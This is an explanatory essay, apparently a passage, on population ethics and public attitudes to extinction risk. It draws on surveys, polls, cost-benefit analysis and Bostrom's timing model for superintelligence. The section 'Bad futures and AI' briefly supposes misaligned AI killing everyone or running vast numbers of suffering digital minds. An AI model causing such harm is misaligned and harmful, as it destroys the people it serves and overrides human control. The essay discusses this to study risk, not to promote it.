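This result depends on the neutral point, where life becomes worth living. MacAskill puts it much lower, perhaps at 1 or 2. On Contestabile's figures, if the neutral point is 2, the suffering weight would have to be about 57 to make the total negative. The choice of neutral point matters much more here than whether the weight is 1.5 or 3.

Contestabile replies that MacAskill is answering a different question. People may prefer a life with more suffering than happiness to not existing, but that doesn't make it a happy life. People evidently distinguish between preferring to be alive and being satisfied with life. In a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, which researches well-being, the point at which people would be indifferent between being alive and being dead averaged 1.3 out of 10. Contestabile cites another result from the institute,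 in which 128 people put the point of being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3.

Premise 3, though, seems to depend on whether a life is worth having, whereas participants in Study 1a judged whether it was better for a world to exist. Caviola and colleagues give the example of Van Gogh, who may have suffered more than he enjoyed but whose achievements might still have made his life worthwhile. The figure of 1.3 is also an imperfect measure of whether a life is worth having, since fear of death could lead people to prefer continuing a life they wouldn't have wanted to begin.

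### From public opinion to worst-case futures

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws a stronger conclusion from these experiments. It starts from Study 3a, in which participants became less keen on adding happy people as populations grew but more opposed to adding unhappy ones. It infers that people think preventing a vast miserable population is more valuable than ensuring a vast happy one, and that the gap would probably widen if humanity settled space. It argues that a representative government would therefore prioritize preventing the worst futures, and that this aim probably has more democratic support than creating a huge happy population. The essay does not claim that public support makes this priority right.

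It cites two other surveys. In one, by the Future of Life Institute, about a third of 14,866 respondents chose minimising suffering as the main goal for a future civilisation, more than chose any other goal. In the other, about 45 per cent of 99 respondents said that no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept a minute of extreme suffering. These results show that many people give suffering special importance, but neither answer had a majority.

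The Center for Reducing Suffering acknowledges that Study 3a included no population larger than 10 billion. The results up to that size give mixed support for extrapolating to larger ones. As the populations grew, ratings for neutral lives fell more than those for unhappy ones, so the gap between them shrank from 1.61 points to 1.16. The general dislike of huge civilisations therefore probably explains much of the growing opposition to unhappy ones. The comparison is imperfect because the scale stops at 1, which limits how far the ratings of unhappy civilisations could fall.

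Study 3c gives another reason for caution. Participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one of a billion people at −50, which has 500,000 times as much suffering in total. On a scale where 7 means definitely choosing the smaller civilisation, the average was 3.80 for gut reactions and 4.22 after reflection, so people were nearly indifferent. When the larger civilisation had only 100,000 people, the averages were 3.12 and 3.19. Participants' concern about the larger civilisation grew with the number of sufferers, as the essay predicts, but only slowly. In Study 3a, the median participant said the ideal size of an unhappy civilisation was 100 rather than zero, which is hard to reconcile with a strong priority on preventing misery.

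Even if the trend continues, we can't infer from it which future to work on, because participants in Study 3a didn't have to choose between preventing a miserable civilisation and securing a happy one. The priority also depends on how likely each future is and how much people can do about it.

### Bad futures and AI

Althaus, who worked on the 2022 experiments, had already argued for more attention to such futures. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which he wrote with Lukas Gloor, discusses events that could cause far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth, often called s-risks. Advanced AI is central to their argument because it could shape what happens across space for a very long time. It might run simulations detailed enough to be conscious, or use conscious programs as workers, without anyone intending them to suffer. It is uncertain whether digital minds could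 suffer. If they could, then on Bostrom's estimate of 10^38 simulated minds, one sufferer in a million would mean 10^32 minds in misery.

Someone with a very high suffering weight could support work to prevent a bad future while doubting the value of preventing extinction. If AI killed everyone and left nothing conscious behind, it would prevent future suffering as well as future happiness. If it killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with suffering minds, the result would be far worse than an empty universe. In the discussion below Caviola's post *The psychology of population ethics*, one commenter suggested arguing for AI safety by emphasizing the suffering that misaligned AI could cause, rather than the happiness that aligned AI could bring. This might persuade more people, but an argument for preventing bad futures isn't always an argument for preventing extinction.

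Ord and MacAskill both expect the future to be good on balance. In *The Precipice*, Ord cites long-term improvements in health, education and poverty as a reason to expect further progress. He also counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so his case for reducing existential risk includes preventing some of the worst futures. In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill argues that people often create good things because they are good, but rarely create bad things because they are bad. That is a reason to think a civilisation with great power over its future will aim for something good, but it's less reassuring about suffering that arises as a by-product. Farmers don't raise chickens to make them suffer, yet billions live in poor conditions, and digital workers could end up in a similar position.

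In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, MacAskill puts more emphasis on improving the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent, but a surviving humanity would achieve only 10 per cent of the value it could. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10 per cent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. This comparison of the size of the two problems doesn't account for how easy each is to solve.

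The case for improving the future also depends less on the suffering weight than the case for preventing extinction does. In the formula above, making one more life in a hundred happy instead of unhappy raises the average value of a life by 0.02 if the weight is 1, and by 1.01 if it is 100. The benefit is positive in both cases.

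## Do people give preventing extinction the priority the argument demands?

Someone who expects the future to be good may still think extinction is terrible mostly because of the deaths. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a comparison that can test for this. He imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. Going from peace to 99 per cent kills billions of people. Going from 99 to 100 per cent kills far fewer but also ends humanity's future. Parfit thought the second difference was greater and predicted that most people would disagree. The astronomical-stakes argument requires the second difference to be enormously greater, because almost all the lives at stake are still to come.

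### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Goodwin was not involved in these studies. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99 per cent to 80 so that recovery would seem plausible. The lower toll makes it easier to agree with Parfit, since the first step now kills only four times as many people as the second. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which step was bigger. The table gives the share who chose the second step and so found extinction "uniquely bad".

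| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Humanity has a utopian future if it survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

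Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him, but a short reminder that humanity could recover from one catastrophe and not the other doubled the share who agreed. In a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that lay views on the badness of extinction may be relatively unstable. The zebra and sterility versions suggest that people normally focus on the victims, though the sterility effect in the US sample could have been due to chance.

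The utopian version comes closest to what longtermists have in mind. It described a very long future without war, crime or depression, and most people thought that losing this future was worse than the deaths of 80 per cent of humanity. But it didn't specify how many people would live in the utopia. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may have influenced some of them more than the lost happiness. So the result doesn't support the premise that value keeps growing with the number of lives.

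In an earlier survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Believing that an extra happy person improves the world was less strongly correlated with thinking extinction was worse, at 0.22. Optimism about the future may therefore influence views on extinction more than population ethics does.

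### A priority, but rarely the highest

In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. Between 7 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die.

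When the researchers asked 185 Americans whether reducing extinction risk "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general", 62.7 per cent agreed. But when another 251 ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average. Healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order all ranked higher, and only transport and car crashes ranked lower. The rankings for extinction varied more than they would have if everyone had answered at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

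The researchers also asked participants for a required likelihood, meaning the probability of extinction this century at which preventing it should become society's very highest priority. The Americans' median estimate of the actual probability was 5 per cent, while their median required likelihood was 30 per cent. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent. Among the Americans, 71.4 per cent gave a required likelihood above their own estimate. Since 62.7 per cent of the same sample had agreed that prevention should already be the highest priority, at least a third of the sample must have contradicted themselves.

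Their answers about money are also hard to take literally. The median American thought that 2 per cent of global income already goes to reducing extinction risk and that 11 per cent should. Global income is more than $100 trillion a year, so even the lower figure would be over $2 trillion. People evidently want more spending, but we can learn little from these numbers about how much they would pay.

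A required likelihood of 30 per cent may be compatible with premise 5, which says to rank options by expected value, because expected value also depends on how much an action reduces the risk and what it costs. Spending money on a 30 per cent risk that nobody can reduce would be pointless, while a risk of one in 10,000 might be well worth removing if doing so were cheap. Ninety-two per cent of participants thought humanity could do something to reduce extinction risk at least slightly, but they may still have doubted that anyone knows which actions would work.

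### Two attempts to change the ranking

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In the first experiment, half of 1,000 Americans considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They said how likely it would have to be for society to make preventing it the very highest priority. All participants then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. Answering about the city first lowered the median answer about the world from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

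That threshold is still far higher than counting lives would suggest. If only expected deaths mattered and both risks were equally easy to reduce, the threshold for eight billion people should be 8,000 times lower than the threshold for a million. On those assumptions, even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should put preventing extinction first once its probability reached 0.0125 per cent.

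Participants next said how they would divide limited resources between extinction risks and each of five current issues. The scale ran from −3, strongly favouring the current issue, to +3, strongly favouring extinction prevention. The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers conclude that people don't mainly base their priorities on the likelihoods they state. Alternatively, the city question may simply have led people to write a smaller number without changing what they thought.

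In the second experiment, some of the 568 American participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most of the trained group (85 per cent) solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers told the group to use the method in the remaining questions. Yet their median required likelihood was 20 per cent, against 22 per cent for the untrained group, and the two groups' priorities were almost identical. The training lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12 to 5 per cent, so more trained than untrained participants thought the risk was below the likelihood they required.

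Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but the difference between their two control groups is a reason to doubt this. The control group in the first experiment favoured preventing extinction, while the untrained control group in the second averaged −0.68 on the same scale, favouring current issues. The first group had just imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, whereas the second had begun by estimating how likely extinction was. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the 1.2-point gap between them is much larger than the effect of either treatment.

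These results have several possible explanations, with different implications for the argument. People might reject expected value as a way of setting priorities, in which case premise 5 lacks public support. They might accept it but fail to apply it to extinction, which would be a mistake rather than a disagreement. Or they might use it but doubt that effective action is possible, or give much more weight to people alive today. The training taught participants how to multiply, but not how much to value the future. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously study preferences about existing people. They also didn't offer participants the choice the argument depends on, between a tiny chance of securing an enormous future and a near-certain benefit now.

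### What polls find about AI

Between July 2022 and March 2024, Coleman and colleagues asked members of online panels about extinction in general. Pollsters have asked about AI directly.

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were by the prospect "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. YouGov found that concern rose during 2025. According to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

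Other polls show how much the results depend on the question. In September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a somewhat lower figure that month. Far fewer people think extinction is likely. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI could end humanity but did not rank AI as an important issue, so very few of the 27 per cent can have put it in their top two.

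This resembles the results about extinction in general, where most people agreed that prevention was important until they had to compare it with something else. But people can support a policy without making it their top issue. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

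### Counting only people alive today

The case for such policies needn't involve future generations. A 5 per cent chance that AI kills eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and reducing that chance to 4.9 per cent would prevent eight million of them. Five per cent was the median estimate in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, though the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

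*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) makes this case with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use. Carl Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and Elliott Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They propose a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US less than $400 billion. They judge that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

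That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even counting only the benefit to them.

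The weakest part of the calculation is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which rests on the authors' judgment rather than any record of success. But the AI measures account for only about $10 billion of the package, so at the same rates they would pay for themselves by reducing the risk of catastrophe by just one in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is close to impossible could doubt even that reduction, but doubts about population ethics don't affect the calculation.

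Shulman and Thornley argue that this approach would reduce existential risk almost as much as a government committed to the astronomical-stakes argument would. The best measures already pass the ordinary test, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. If two safeguards would each halve a 1 per cent risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second removes a quarter of a point.

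Protecting people alive today can also be a reason to build advanced AI quickly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets future generations aside and asks when a launch would best serve existing people. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might find cures for disease and ageing. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

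(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

Delaying a launch also gives safety research time to make it less dangerous. In the simplest version of Bostrom's timing model, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and about nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. When the risk is already low, reducing it by one more percentage point is worth a delay of only about five months. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had judged the same reduction worth more than ten million years of delay. Safety research is worthwhile whether or not future generations count, but very long pauses are much easier to justify if they do.

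The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom writes in the paper that his models do not on their own support any particular policy, and he suggests moving quickly to develop advanced AI and then perhaps pausing before full deployment. In his calculation, the prospect of very long lives can make up for a high chance that everyone dies, which many people would refuse to accept. The calculation also leaves out human progress and future generations, which the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey gave as major reasons why extinction would be bad.

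### Legitimacy and feasibility

Shulman and Thornley call a strong longtermist policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. Such a policy might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and restrict useful technologies for the sake of tiny reductions in risk. Their definition concerns whether a government could keep enough support to carry out the policy, not whether it would have the right to do so. A popular safety law may be legitimate and still fail because few voters make AI their top issue, and an unpopular measure may pass because few people are paying attention.

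In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) describe three common accounts of legitimacy, which require the consent of the governed, a fair democratic procedure, or a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. Many longtermist policies could fail on any of these accounts if most citizens don't share longtermist priorities. Measures that also protect people alive today are more likely to meet these requirements. Schmidt and Barrett also cite a survey in which most lawyers and laypeople wanted the law to do much more for future generations.

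A longtermist might reply that procedure matters less when trillions of lives are at stake. Schmidt and Barrett note that few theorists think a state can make itself legitimate by doing enough good. They add that longtermists should themselves be wary of a government that declares a permanent emergency, since it might entrench bad values for a very long time.

Another reply is that democracy already excludes most of the people its decisions affect, because future generations cannot vote. This is a stronger argument for considering the welfare of people who will exist than for ensuring that more people exist. If humanity dies out, there will be no future generations whose right to representation was violated.

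Some critics think longtermism is undemocratic. Schmidt and Barrett report the worry that its dependence on private donors, including billionaires, is elitist, and cite Rob Reich and other critics of philanthropy. The results from Schubert and colleagues add to the worry, because 86 per cent of people committed to reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, compared with about a fifth of the public. Schmidt and Barrett reply that the objection may apply more to philanthropists who bypass democratic institutions than to those who try to reform them. This is only a partial answer, since wealthy donors can also pay for lobbying.

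Shulman and Thornley propose a stricter limit. They argue that longtermists should try to persuade the public, but should not urge governments to spend more than cost-benefit analysis supports, including what citizens would pay for their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. As grounds for optimism, they cite Caviola and colleagues' finding that people tend to think creating happy people is good, and the effects of the reminder and the utopian future in Schubert and colleagues' study. Neither study tested whether people would pay for anything, so the $5 is only an illustration.
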